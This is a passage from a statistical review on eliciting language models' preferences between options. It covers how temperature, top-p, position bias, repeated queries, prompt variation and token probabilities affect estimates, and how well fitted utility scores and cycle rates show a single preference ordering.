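At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the token with the highest logit. The formula is undefined at 0, but its limit as the temperature approaches 0 gives the same result. Every preference then looks certain, as in the first row of the table, so the researcher learns which option the model prefers but not how strongly.

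Top-p sampling, another common setting, can have the same effect at ordinary temperatures. It keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold $p$. With a logit gap of 3 between two labels, the more likely one has a probability of 95%, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes the other and the model never chooses it. Buchanan and Foster set the threshold to 1 to keep the whole vocabulary.

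High temperatures cause a different problem, because the software samples from the whole vocabulary and not only from the two labels. Suppose A has a logit of 0.41, B has a logit of 0, and 100,000 other tokens have logits of −15 each. At a temperature of 1, about 1% of replies name neither label. That share rises to 66% at a temperature of 1.5 and 96% at 2. Among the replies that name a label at a temperature of 2, A leads by 55 to 45, as the two-label formula predicts. A is still the preferred option, but the researcher has to discard 96% of the replies to see this.

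Real models can lose a lot of probability this way even at a temperature of 1. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the labels. Most of the other models put almost none there.

### Why temperature is not a tremble

Raising the temperature shrinks the logit gap between options, but an option with a large enough lead still wins nearly every time. Trembles have the same effect whatever the gap, so when they are common, no lead is large enough for an option to win nearly every time.

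Unusable replies can create trembles if a program assigns them to A or B by coin flip. In the example above, assigning every unusable reply this way would produce a tremble rate of 0.66 at a temperature of 1.5. Helzner avoids this by recording such replies as missing.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove trembles. Suppose a language model starts 80% of its replies by declaring that it will pick at random, and then names the parrot or the kayak with almost equal probability. In the other 20%, it always names the parrot. At a temperature of 1, it names the parrot about 60% of the time, so the majority answer is the preferred one. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the more common opening and then names whichever option has the slightly higher logit. If that is the kayak, it names the kayak every time. A researcher could easily mistake this for a strong preference, even though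 it comes from a nearly random choice.

### When several routes lead to the same answer

The guarantee about direction applies when each option corresponds to a single token. Even the label "A" may not meet this condition, because many vocabularies contain it both with and without a leading space. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of all such variants. The combined logit of a label is then

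$$\tau\ln\sum_r e^{\ell_r/\tau}$$

where $r$ runs over the variants. Since this number itself depends on the temperature, the gap between two labels is no longer a fixed quantity that temperature merely divides.

The same thing happens when several lines of reasoning end in the same answer. Suppose a model's first token determines which of three lines of reasoning it will follow. One of them, with a logit of 1, leads to A. The other two, with logits of 0, both lead to B. The probability of A is

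$$p = \frac{e^{1/\tau}}{e^{1/\tau}+2}$$

which is 58% at a temperature of 1 and 45% at a temperature of 2. The majority answer switches at a temperature of about 1.44. At low temperatures the strongest single line of reasoning decides the result, while at high temperatures the number of lines matters more. If each line leading to B had its own counterpart leading to A that was at least as strong, A could not fall behind at any temperature.

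The switch can also happen at temperatures below 1, which researchers use more often. If, at a temperature of 1, the line leading to A has a probability of 40% and the two leading to B have 30% each, the model chooses B 60% of the time. Below a temperature of about 0.42, it chooses A more often than B, and at 0 it always chooses A.

Unequal numbers of routes aren't necessary for a reversal. Suppose a model thinks first about company 60% of the time and about upkeep 40% of the time. After thinking about company, it names the parrot 55% of the time, and after thinking about upkeep, 5% of the time. Temperature affects both the choice of topic and the choice of answer:

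| Temperature | Thinks about company | Names the parrot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 65% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the model chooses the kayak almost twice as often as the parrot. At 0, it always chooses the parrot, because its reasoning never reaches the topic that counts heavily against the parrot. The preferred option may therefore depend on the temperature when a model reasons before choosing, so researchers should report the temperature along with the preference. If the aim is to predict what users will see, the most relevant temperature is the one at which they use the model.

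Answers that span several tokens raise the same difficulty, even when the model does no reasoning. A model might write "the parrot", "a parrot" or "I'd take the parrot", each a different sequence of tokens that expresses the same choice. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by ending the prompt with "I choose Option", so that the next token should be the label.

When four models instead explained their reasoning before choosing, the estimated scale $\kappa$ rose in all four, nearly fivefold in Llama 3.1 8B. A given difference between the assets therefore led to a more decisive final choice. Temperature then has less effect on the last token, and more of the remaining variation presumably comes from the reasoning before it.

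There is evidence from tasks with correct answers that temperature does more to long replies than flatten probabilities. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, gave four models programming problems, mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2.

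Almost every question followed one of two patterns. In the first, the model always succeeded at a temperature of 0 and did worse as the temperature rose. In the second, it always failed at 0, improved up to some best temperature, and then got worse. For many questions in the second group, the best temperature was very close to 0. These were typically easy questions, on which a little randomness was enough for the model to avoid a wrong answer it would otherwise have repeated every time.

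A choice between two single tokens can't behave like this. Raising the temperature makes the option that loses at a temperature of 0 more likely, but never more than 50% likely. Orly and colleagues measured accuracy rather than preference, and a programming problem has far more possible answers than a choice between a parrot and a kayak. Their results show that a model's fixed answer at 0 can be a poor guide to its answers at slightly higher temperatures, but not how often this happens with preferences.

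### Experiments on choices without a correct answer

Helzner tested the effect of temperature on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024 that are now several generations old. In one task, the models chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, they chose between gambles on balls drawn from urns, with prizes of up to $3 and sometimes uncertain odds.

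Helzner tested each model on each task at five temperatures, from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude, whose provider doesn't allow higher values. At each temperature, the model chose among two to four options in about 100 problems, each presented three times with the options in different positions, for a total of 300 choices. Helzner then estimated the model's sensitivity to expected utility.

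| Model and task | Change in sensitivity per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability of a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 77% |

GPT-4o clearly became less sensitive as the temperature rose, but the results for Claude are inconclusive. Helzner calculated that the insurance experiment could reliably detect only a decline in sensitivity of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, which would roughly halve Claude's sensitivity between temperatures 0 and 1. A decline as steep as GPT-4o's on the same task could have gone undetected, so there's no good evidence that the two models respond differently to temperature.

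GPT-4o's sensitivity also fell much less than the one-token formula predicts. If sampling were the only source of noise, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 would cut sensitivity to a fifth. On the urn task, it fell only by about half, from 107 to 52. At a temperature of 0, where there should be almost no sampling noise, sensitivity should have been extremely high, but the estimate was 110.

One likely explanation is that the statistical model treats every departure from expected utility as noise, even departures that are the same each time. Raising the temperature can add to this noise, but lowering it can't remove the part that comes from the statistical model's poor fit. The language models also wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble before choosing, and used the same temperature for both steps. Since they based their choices on these assessments, changes in the assessments may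 account for some of the decline.

Lower sensitivity does not establish that the preferred options stayed the same. Helzner fitted beliefs and utilities separately at each temperature, so the preferred options could have changed without affecting the estimated sensitivity.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that looked more directly for changes in what a model prefers. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B compared 15 countries, two at a time, on six questions, such as which has better vibes and which has a higher life expectancy. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing, so temperature could in principle reverse its preference. The experiment used six temperatures from 0 to 1 and put the questions in five settings, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post.

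Of the 150 comparisons between temperatures, 8 showed a statistically significant difference in the model's choices. Chance alone would produce about 7.5 at the usual 5% threshold. Changing the setting produced significant differences much more often, in 22 of 60 comparisons for the same model.

The test had limited power to detect changes in close choices, because Trhlik and colleagues kept only the decisions on which the model named the same country in both orders. These made up about 80% of the total in their main experiment, and the discarded decisions probably include many near ties. They also tested no temperature above 1. Within that range, there is no sign that temperature often reverses this model's preferences, even when the model reasons first.

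Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, compared temperatures across more models but with a coarser measure. They wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action, one closer to secular or emancipative values and the other to religious or obedient ones. Eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several Russian systems, answered at temperature 0 and again at the temperature each developer recommended.

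The models ranked similarly at both temperatures on how often they chose the secular or emancipative option, with much more agreement than chance would produce. This supports using either temperature to compare models. It is weaker evidence about individual preferences, because each score averages over about 112 scenarios. If a model's choices changed in opposite directions in different scenarios, the changes could cancel out and leave its score the same.

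### Why temperature 0 doesn't remove noise from an evaluation

Researchers often set the temperature to 0 so that others can reproduce their results. This removes most of the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt, so the repeats add almost no information. Didenko and colleagues asked 20 models each question 30 or 50 times at a temperature of 0. Six models never changed an answer, and even the least consistent model's repeated answers agreed 91.7% of the time. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, but for a typical model these contained only as much information as 227 independent answers, about one per scenario.

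Repeating a question at a temperature of 0 also repeats any bias in the way it is asked. Didenko and colleagues could classify the options automatically in 141 scenarios, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of them. They kept the order fixed after a pilot study found no substantial order effects, but they no longer have the details needed to judge how small an effect it could have detected. If a model tends to pick the second option, its score will be too high no matter how many times it answers.

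Showing both orders at a temperature of 0 doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose a model prefers the parrot by 0.41 logits, and whichever option comes first gains 1 logit. At a temperature of 1, the parrot wins 80% of the time when it is first and 36% of the time when it is second, so the preference shows up as an average of 58%. At a temperature of 0, the model always names the first option because the position effect is larger than the preference, so the average is exactly 50% and the preference is hidden, though it hasn't changed.

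When two options are close, models fairly often pick the same position in both orders. The seven open-weight models Buchanan and Foster tested did this 14% of the time when one asset offered a higher return for more risk.

Setting the temperature to 0 can make averages over many questions less precise, an objection that Didenko and colleagues take from Miller's work on evaluating language models. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model's probability of choosing the secular option varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. If the researcher asks each question many times, the sampling noise averages out, leaving only the variance between questions, which is 1/12. At a temperature of 0, each question yields either 0 or 1 however often the researcher asks it, and the variance is 1/4. The variance is also 1/4 at a temperature of 1 if the researcher asks each question only once, so a temperature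 of 0 is no more precise even then.

Temperature can also change the average. Suppose the model's probability of choosing the secular option is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses that option two-thirds of the time. At a temperature of 0, it does so on three-quarters of the questions, those where the probability is above one half. The three-quarters figure correctly measures how often the model prefers the secular option, but it overstates how often a user would see the model choose it at a temperature of 1.

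A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Didenko and colleagues cite a warning in Anthropic's documentation that the same input may still produce different outputs. They also describe a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a large open-weight model gave 80 different replies to 1,000 identical requests at a temperature of 0. The replies differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly change the results of the arithmetic. When two tokens are almost tied, that change can decide which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply may then differ. With software that makes the calculation independent of the batch, all 1,000 replies were the same. Commercial providers don't currently guarantee identical replies, and the settings that enforce them reduce the number of requests a server can handle by about a third.

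Taking one answer per question at a model's default temperature can also mislead. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) had four models choose which of two simulated patients to treat first. They scored how far each model adjusted its reliance on certain details as those details became more informative, where 1 means as much as a statistical benchmark and 0 means not at all. With one answer per question, no model scored above 0.15. When they measured GPT-5.6 Terra repeatedly, it scored 0.28 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.53).

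## How many repeated queries are needed to recover the preferred option?

Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question $N$ times, in separate conversations at a fixed temperature, and infers that the model prefers whichever option it names more often. The number of queries needed depends on how far the probability of choosing the preferred option is above one half. Trembles bring that probability closer to one half, so the researcher needs more answers to detect the preference.

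### How often the majority is right

Score each answer 1 if the model names the parrot and 0 if it names the kayak. A single score has a mean of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$. If the answers are independent, their variances add up, so the share of parrots, $\hat p$, has a variance of

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{N\,p(1-p)}{N^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

If the model prefers the parrot, the majority is right whenever $\hat p$ is above one half. For an odd number of answers, the exact chance of this is

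$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

If a coin flip settles ties, a majority vote over an even number of queries is no more accurate than one over the odd number just below it. Liu (2026) points out in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that a 66th answer adds nothing to the accuracy of 65.

With many answers, $\hat p$ roughly follows a normal distribution, and the chance of a correct majority is about

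$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}\right)$$

For 95% reliability, the fraction in brackets has to equal 1.645. To bring in the trembles, let $m = 2p-1 = (1-\alpha)(2F-1)$ be the expected lead of the parrot as a share of all answers. Then $p-\tfrac12 = m/2$ and $p(1-p) = (1-m^2)/4$, and solving for $N$ gives

$$N \approx 1.645^2\,\frac{1-m^2}{m^2} \approx \frac{2.7}{(1-\alpha)^2(2F-1)^2}$$

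The last step ignores $m^2$ in the numerator, which makes little difference when the choice is close.

If the core choice probability is 0.6 and the model never trembles, $m$ is 0.2 and the researcher needs about 65 answers. At a tremble rate of 0.5, $m$ falls to 0.1 and the number rises to about 268. The table gives the number of answers for 95% reliability in other cases:

| Core choice probability $F$ | No trembles | $\alpha=0.2$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.8$ |
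|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 268 | 420 | 1,080 | 6,760 |
| 60% | 65 | 103 | 268 | 1,690 |
| 75% | 9 | 15 | 41 | 268 |

The number 268 appears three times because the required number of answers depends on $\alpha$ and $F$ only through the product of $1-\alpha$ and $2F-1$. A near tie without trembles takes as many answers as a clear preference with a tremble rate of 0.8. A researcher can therefore plan the experiment from a rough guess at $p$, without knowing whether it reflects a near tie or frequent trembles.

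These figures rest on the normal approximation. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to give a stricter guarantee. With two options, the preferred option fails to win a majority with probability at most $e^{-Nm^2/2}$. Getting this bound below 5% takes 150 answers instead of 65. With more options, one multiplies the bound by the number of rivals and sets $m$ to the lead over the runner-up. Trembles shrink that lead by a factor of $1-\alpha$ too, so the number of answers needed grows in the same way.

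Measuring the strength of a preference takes more answers than finding its direction. If $p$ is 0.6, estimating it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 370 answers. At a tremble rate of 0.5, estimating $F$ that precisely takes about 1,500 answers, even if the researcher already knows the tremble rate.

All this assumes that $p$ is on the correct side of one half. As Liu notes, with more answers the majority becomes certain to fall on whichever side $p$ is on. The position-biased model described earlier ($\alpha=0.5$, $F=0.6$) chose A 75% of the time when A came first but only 35% when it came second. If A always came second, 65 answers would give the wrong majority 99% of the time. With half the answers in each order, about 225 are enough for 95% reliability. That's fewer than the 268 needed when a fair coin sets the order, because balancing the orders removes some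 of the variation.

### Stopping when the lead is large enough

A plan with 95% reliability can still produce a result that is much less than 95% certain. If 65 answers split 33 to 32, the researcher has learned very little. Suppose the researcher knows that the model names its preferred option, parrot or kayak, 60% of the time, but not which option that is. Each "parrot" answer multiplies the odds that the model prefers the parrot by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each "kayak" answer divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on the size of the lead, not on the total number of answers. Starting from even odds, a lead of one answer gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and a lead of eight gives odds of about 26 to 1.

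The researcher could therefore stop as soon as either option leads by eight answers. If the model chooses its preferred option 60% of the time, as assumed, this rule identifies that option 96% of the time and takes 37 answers on average, compared with 65 for the fixed plan. If the true figure is 55%, the rule is right only 83% of the time. If the model is exactly indifferent, the rule still stops, after 64 answers on average, and the researcher reports a preference that doesn't exist.

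*BARS* (2026) proposes a stopping rule for cases where the probabilities are unknown beforehand. The user sets a budget and a maximum error rate, and the procedure either returns the majority answer or reports that the budget is too small to determine it. The version with a proven guarantee requires an upper limit on the number of possible answers, which a forced choice provides. The experiments on language models used a simpler version without that guarantee.

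### Sampling noise and differences between prompts

So far every answer has come from one prompt. A prompt with different wording or context may have a different choice probability, and a researcher usually wants to know what the model prefers across many reasonable prompts. Let $p_i$ be the probability of choosing the parrot under prompt $i$, and $\sigma_b$ the standard deviation of these probabilities between prompts. If the researcher picks $J$ prompts at random and collects $K$ answers to each, the overall share of parrots has a variance of

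$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{J} + \frac{\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{JK}$$

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the law of total variance to repeated answers in safety tests. The law splits the variance into a part from differences between prompts and a part from sampling noise. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the part from sampling noise.

Suppose the average probability is 0.6 and the standard deviation between prompts is 0.15. A researcher with 1,000 queries could divide them in several ways:

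| Design | Variance from prompts | Variance from sampling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1,000 answers | 0.0225 | 0.0002 | 0.15 |
| 20 prompts, 50 answers each | 0.0011 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.015 |

The first design can also get the direction wrong. If the probabilities are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the prompts have a $p_i$ below one half, although the average is 0.6. A researcher who chose one of these prompts would usually conclude, with apparent confidence, that the model prefers the kayak. With 20 prompts and 50 answers each, the risk of getting the direction wrong is about 0.3%.

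If the tremble rate is the same for every prompt, it shrinks the average lead and the differences between prompts by the same factor. The researcher therefore needs more answers but not more prompts. In this example, seven prompts with unlimited answers to each would give 95% reliability at any tremble rate below 1.

If only one prompt matters, such as when a company always uses the same one, the first term drops out and repeating that prompt is the right approach. Repeats also help measure how much of the variation is sampling noise. Liu shows that two answers per question are enough for this, because they differ with probability $2\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$. In the example, 43.5% of pairs would disagree. Half of that, 0.2175, is the sampling variance of a single answer. Subtracting it from the total variance, $0.6\times0.4=0.24$, leaves 0.0225, the variance between prompts.

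Some quantities can't be estimated from one answer per prompt. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, considers how often a model departs from its own most common answer, averaged over prompts. With a single answer to each prompt, the estimate is always zero. Nowak derives an upper bound on the squared error and finds that the bound is lowest when the number of prompts and the number of repeats both grow with the square root of the total number of queries. For 1,000 queries, that means about 20 prompts with 50 answers each.

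In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. Differences between prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and differences between answers to the same prompt explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4% and 34%. Several of the prompts gave the models new strategies, such as adopting a creative persona, so the 36% probably overstates the effect of rewording alone. The results concern creative writing, and the balance could be different for preferences.

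Averaging over a few prompt variations may remove much of the difference between prompts. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), language models graded each answer ten times by choosing from a list of scores. For models with a strong position bias, average grades were closer to human grades when the order of the list varied than when it stayed the same. About three random orders gave most of the possible improvement.

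### Why repeated answers are not independent respondents

When one model answers the same prompt 1,000 times, all the answers come from a single probability. They are independent once the prompt is fixed, so the formula for sampling noise is correct, but they describe only that model's response to that prompt. A survey that asks 1,000 randomly chosen people once each supports conclusions about the population because it samples many people's tastes.

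Across prompts, the answers are correlated, because two answers to the same prompt share its $p_i$. Liu gives the correlation as

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability. In the example it is only 0.09. But $N$ answers with $K$ to each prompt carry as much information about the average as $N/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ answers to separate prompts. By this measure, 1,000 answers to one prompt are worth about 11 answers to separate prompts, and 50 answers to each of 20 prompts are worth about 179. An ordinary significance test that counts all 1,000 as separate respondents will exaggerate the evidence. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) avoids this by fitting a statistical model that treats answers to variants of the same question as a group.

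Standard questionnaire statistics can also fail if a researcher treats repeated runs of one model as separate people. Cronbach's alpha is high when respondents who score high on one question also score high on related ones, but repeated runs have no lasting differences of this kind. When *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) treated each model's 30 runs as observations, a model with very stable answers could have an alpha near or below zero. In a human sample, that result would suggest an unreliable questionnaire, but here it partly reflects how little the runs vary.

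To compare two models, a researcher should give both the same prompts. A prompt that pushes both towards the parrot then has less effect on the difference between them. The analysis keeps this advantage only if it pairs the two models' answers to each prompt.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

For a single pair of options, repeating the question is most efficient. If all the choices are close, comparing the parrot and the kayak indirectly, by asking about each against an umbrella, takes four times as many answers for the same precision, because each comparison gets half the answers and their errors add up.

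Shared items become an advantage when the researcher compares a whole set of options. Suppose the researcher collects 20 answers about each of the 45 pairs that ten options form, 900 in total. If the model has consistent Bradley–Terry scores and the choices are close, these answers estimate each utility gap as precisely as 100 answers about that pair alone would. Collecting 100 answers about every pair would take 4,500 queries. Using fewer queries relies on the assumption that the scores explain all the pairs, so the researcher still needs some direct comparisons to test it.

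Answers on close pairs also give more information about the scores than answers on lopsided pairs. Without trembles, estimating the score gap equally precisely takes about five times as many answers for a pair with a 95% favourite as for an evenly matched pair. With a known tremble rate of 0.2, it takes about 13 times as many. But a design with only close pairs would leave the tremble rate unknown, because the researcher estimates it from the lopsided ones.

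Mazeika and colleagues chose pairs adaptively when they fitted utilities to 500 outcomes. Testing all 124,750 pairs would have taken about 2.5 million answers per model, because they usually collected ten answers for each of the two orders of a pair. They began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a Thurstonian model. They then repeatedly added pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, refitting the model each time. This gave more accurate utilities than random pairs did for the same number of queries.

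If the model picks its preferred option in a close pair 60% of the time, the majority of twenty answers is right only 81% of the time, so the fit relies on combining evidence across pairs. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted means changed more with the number of answers per prompt than with the temperature.

Adaptive methods can perform poorly when many answers are random. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated listeners comparing up to 32 sounds, with random errors reversing 10% to 40% of the results (tremble rates of 20% to 80%). A Bayesian method that picks the most informative pair generally gave accurate scores, but when the comparisons were very noisy, simpler methods that pair sounds with similar current scores could do better. They suggest that noisy results lead the Bayesian method to choose the wrong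 pairs to compare next. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairs.

A researcher can also decide adaptively how often to repeat each question. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) update a probability distribution for each question as responses arrive, and next query the question where they expect another response to reduce uncertainty most. They aim to count the questions on which the probability of some behaviour exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one half, this would mean counting the pairs in which a model prefers the first option.

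One test used 80 questions and recorded which of two OpenAI models gave the preferred answer to each. The method needed less than half as many queries as repeating every question equally often. It offered little advantage in a test of harmful requests, because the model treated nearly all of them the same way. Kher and colleagues also warn that confidence intervals designed for a fixed number of answers don't apply when earlier results determine which question is asked next.

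### Reading token probabilities

When a provider reveals token probabilities, a researcher can avoid much of the sampling noise. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, find the first token that shows which option the model is choosing, take the probabilities of the possible choices at that point, and rescale them to sum to one. They call the result the model's belief, $b$, although it is just the probability of each choice given the text so far.

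At a temperature of 1, the average of $b$ over many runs equals the choice probability $p$. The text before the decisive token can vary, but in each run the chance of choosing the parrot is exactly that run's $b$. The variance of a sampled choice is therefore

$$p(1-p) = \operatorname{Var}(b) + \operatorname{E}[b(1-b)]$$

Using $b$ instead of the choice removes the second term. If the decisive token comes first, $b$ is the same in every run, so one run gives $p$ exactly.

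Sun and Zhang tested this by having GPT-4o choose between buying Huggies nappies, Pampers nappies or neither. Huggies cost 30 cents each, and the price of Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. They repeated the choice 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices. The average variance was 0.111 for choices and 0.0046 for token probabilities, so estimating from choices would take about 24 times as many runs to be equally precise.

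They then estimated how much each extra cent reduced the utility of a brand, using 13 of the prices. The estimate from all 1,000 choices per price served as the reference. The table shows the average estimate over 1,000 random samples of runs, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Runs per price | Sampled choices | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.754 (19.488) | −0.468 (0.046) |
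| 2 | −0.846 (2.522) | −0.466 (0.035) |
| 3 | −0.549 (0.533) | −0.465 (0.027) |
| 100 | −0.464 (0.022) | −0.463 (0.005) |
| 1,000 (reference) | −0.463 | −0.463 |

The estimate from one choice per price is probably so extreme because some samples happen to switch cleanly from Pampers to Huggies at a certain price. The best-fitting price effect is then infinite, as with a chooser who never varies. To get within 10% of the reference 95% of the time, Sun and Zhang needed 93 runs per price using choices and 5 using token probabilities. To get within 5%, they needed 383 using choices and 16 using token probabilities.

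The advantage shrinks when a model reasons before answering, because $b$ may then be close to 0 or 1 and provide little more information than the choice itself. At temperatures other than 1, the average of $b$ may also differ from the choice probability at temperature 1, because temperature affects the text before the decisive token.

### Stable within a model, different between models

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, tried another way of getting more from each query. They asked nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to write out a probability for each of 300 options, which were either US airports a traveller might fly to, restaurants or household products. They repeated each request up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2.

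The most probable options settled quickly. In the main airport experiment, the top five destinations in two answers had an average overlap of 0.72, where 1 means identical, and about half of the pairs of answers had the same five. Less likely destinations kept changing, though together they accounted for nearly 40% of the probability. The same pattern appeared for restaurants and products.

Different models often favoured different destinations. Between Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the overlap of the top five was only about 0.1. Pairs of these models agreed on the most likely destination for 5% to 30% of the 20 traveller profiles, depending on the pair. Huang and colleagues measured Qwen and Mistral models in the same way and found that models of different sizes disagreed to a similar degree.

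This doesn't show that a handful of forced choices is enough. Each answer in the experiment listed probabilities for many options, which gave far more information than a single choice would. The low temperature also helped. In a separate test, the overlap of the top five fell from 0.93 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.81 at 1. The probabilities a model writes down also may not match how often it would choose each option.

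The disagreement between models adds a third source of variance. Researchers need to sample several models to generalise about language models, just as they need several prompts to generalise across prompts. More answers from Llama 70B make the estimate of its preferences more precise, but they don't show what the 405B version prefers.

### Twenty answers in place of one

Wu and Xiao checked whether their results on ranking patients depended on taking one answer per prompt. They changed certain details in a patient's record and measured by how many percentage points a model's chance of choosing that patient rose. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they compared one answer at temperature 0 with 20 answers at temperature 1, which took 7,920 queries in each of two conditions.

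| Condition | Statistical benchmark | One answer, temperature 0 | Twenty answers, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details carry no information | 0 | 22.7 | 16.7 (95% interval 14.0 to 19.5) |
| Details predict the patient's risk | 23.2 | 22.2 | 16.3 (95% interval 13.0 to 19.6) |

The 20 answers supported the same main finding, that the model relied on details that carried no information and relied on them no more when they became useful. But both effects were about six points lower. Wu and Xiao note that they changed the temperature and the number of answers together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either one. The temperature is more likely to have caused the drop, because averaging more answers at a fixed temperature makes this kind of estimate more precise without changing its expected value. At a temperature of 0, a change in a choice probability from just below one half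 to just above it counts as a complete reversal.

The difference matters most in the second condition. With one answer per prompt, the model seemed to give the informative details about the right weight, but with 20 answers, it gave them too little.

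## Do language models' choices fit one preference ordering plus noise?

With enough repeated answers, researchers can find the preferred option in every pair, but those preferences may still contradict one another. To test whether a single ordering explains them, researchers fit one score per option to the choices and check how well the scores predict which option wins. The predictions are usually good, but this is weaker evidence for a single ordering when the pairs were easy to predict.

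### Five hundred outcomes with one score each

The best-known evidence for a single ordering comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer. The models range from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They date from 2023 and 2024, so all are now several generations old.

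They pooled the answers to each pair, usually ten in each order at a temperature of 1, and fitted a Thurstonian model in which every outcome has its own mean utility and variance, giving 1,000 parameters for 500 outcomes. They tested the fit on held-out pairs by checking whether the language model had more often chosen the outcome with the higher mean utility.

Accuracy on these held-out pairs rose steadily with scale, measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Larger models also chose more decisively, and their preferences formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples were cyclic. If a coin flip decided every pair, 25% would be cyclic, because two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple form a cycle.

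These results show that the larger models do not answer at random. They are weaker evidence about utilities, because the accuracy test checks only the order of the fitted means, not the distances between them.

Some of the rise with scale could also come from larger models choosing more decisively, even if their preference orderings are no more stable. If a model picks its preferred outcome only 60% of the time, the majority of twenty answers will be wrong for about one pair in five, so even perfect scores would seem to fail on those pairs. At 90%, the majority is almost never wrong.

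### How coarse could the ordering be?

A model doesn't need a detailed ranking to do well on these measures. Suppose it sorts a large set of outcomes into $k$ equally large tiers, such as "wonderful", "fine" and "terrible". It always prefers the higher tier, and within a tier the winner of each pair is random. The best possible scores predict every pair that spans two tiers and half of the rest, for an accuracy of $1-1/(2k)$. A cycle can arise only when all three outcomes are in the same tier, so the share of cyclic triples is $1/(4k^2)$.

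| Number of tiers | Accuracy on random pairs | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 83% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 7 | 93% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.3% |

A model with six tiers and no preferences within them should therefore have a cycle rate just under 1%. To show that an ordering is finer than this, researchers have to report accuracy separately for pairs whose scores are close.

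### All 10,296 pairs

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the same method to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in December 2025. Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each of 48 teaching principles that a panel of experts had settled on. An AI tutor follows the principle in one scenario, does something neutral in another and goes against the principle in the third. The 144 scenarios form 10,296 pairs, and Autenrieth asked the model about each pair ten times, five in each order. The highest fitted utility was 6.62, for adapting automatically to a learner's visual impairment, and the lowest was −9.65, for portraying Western culture as superior.

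The scores predicted GPT-5.1's majority choice in 92.79% of pairs, and only 22 of 10,000 randomly chosen triples were cyclic. Autenrieth measured accuracy on the same pairs that produced the scores, which usually overstates the fit, but the effect is probably small with so many pairs per scenario. If every majority had been random, ranking the scenarios by number of wins would have matched only about 55% of the pairs.

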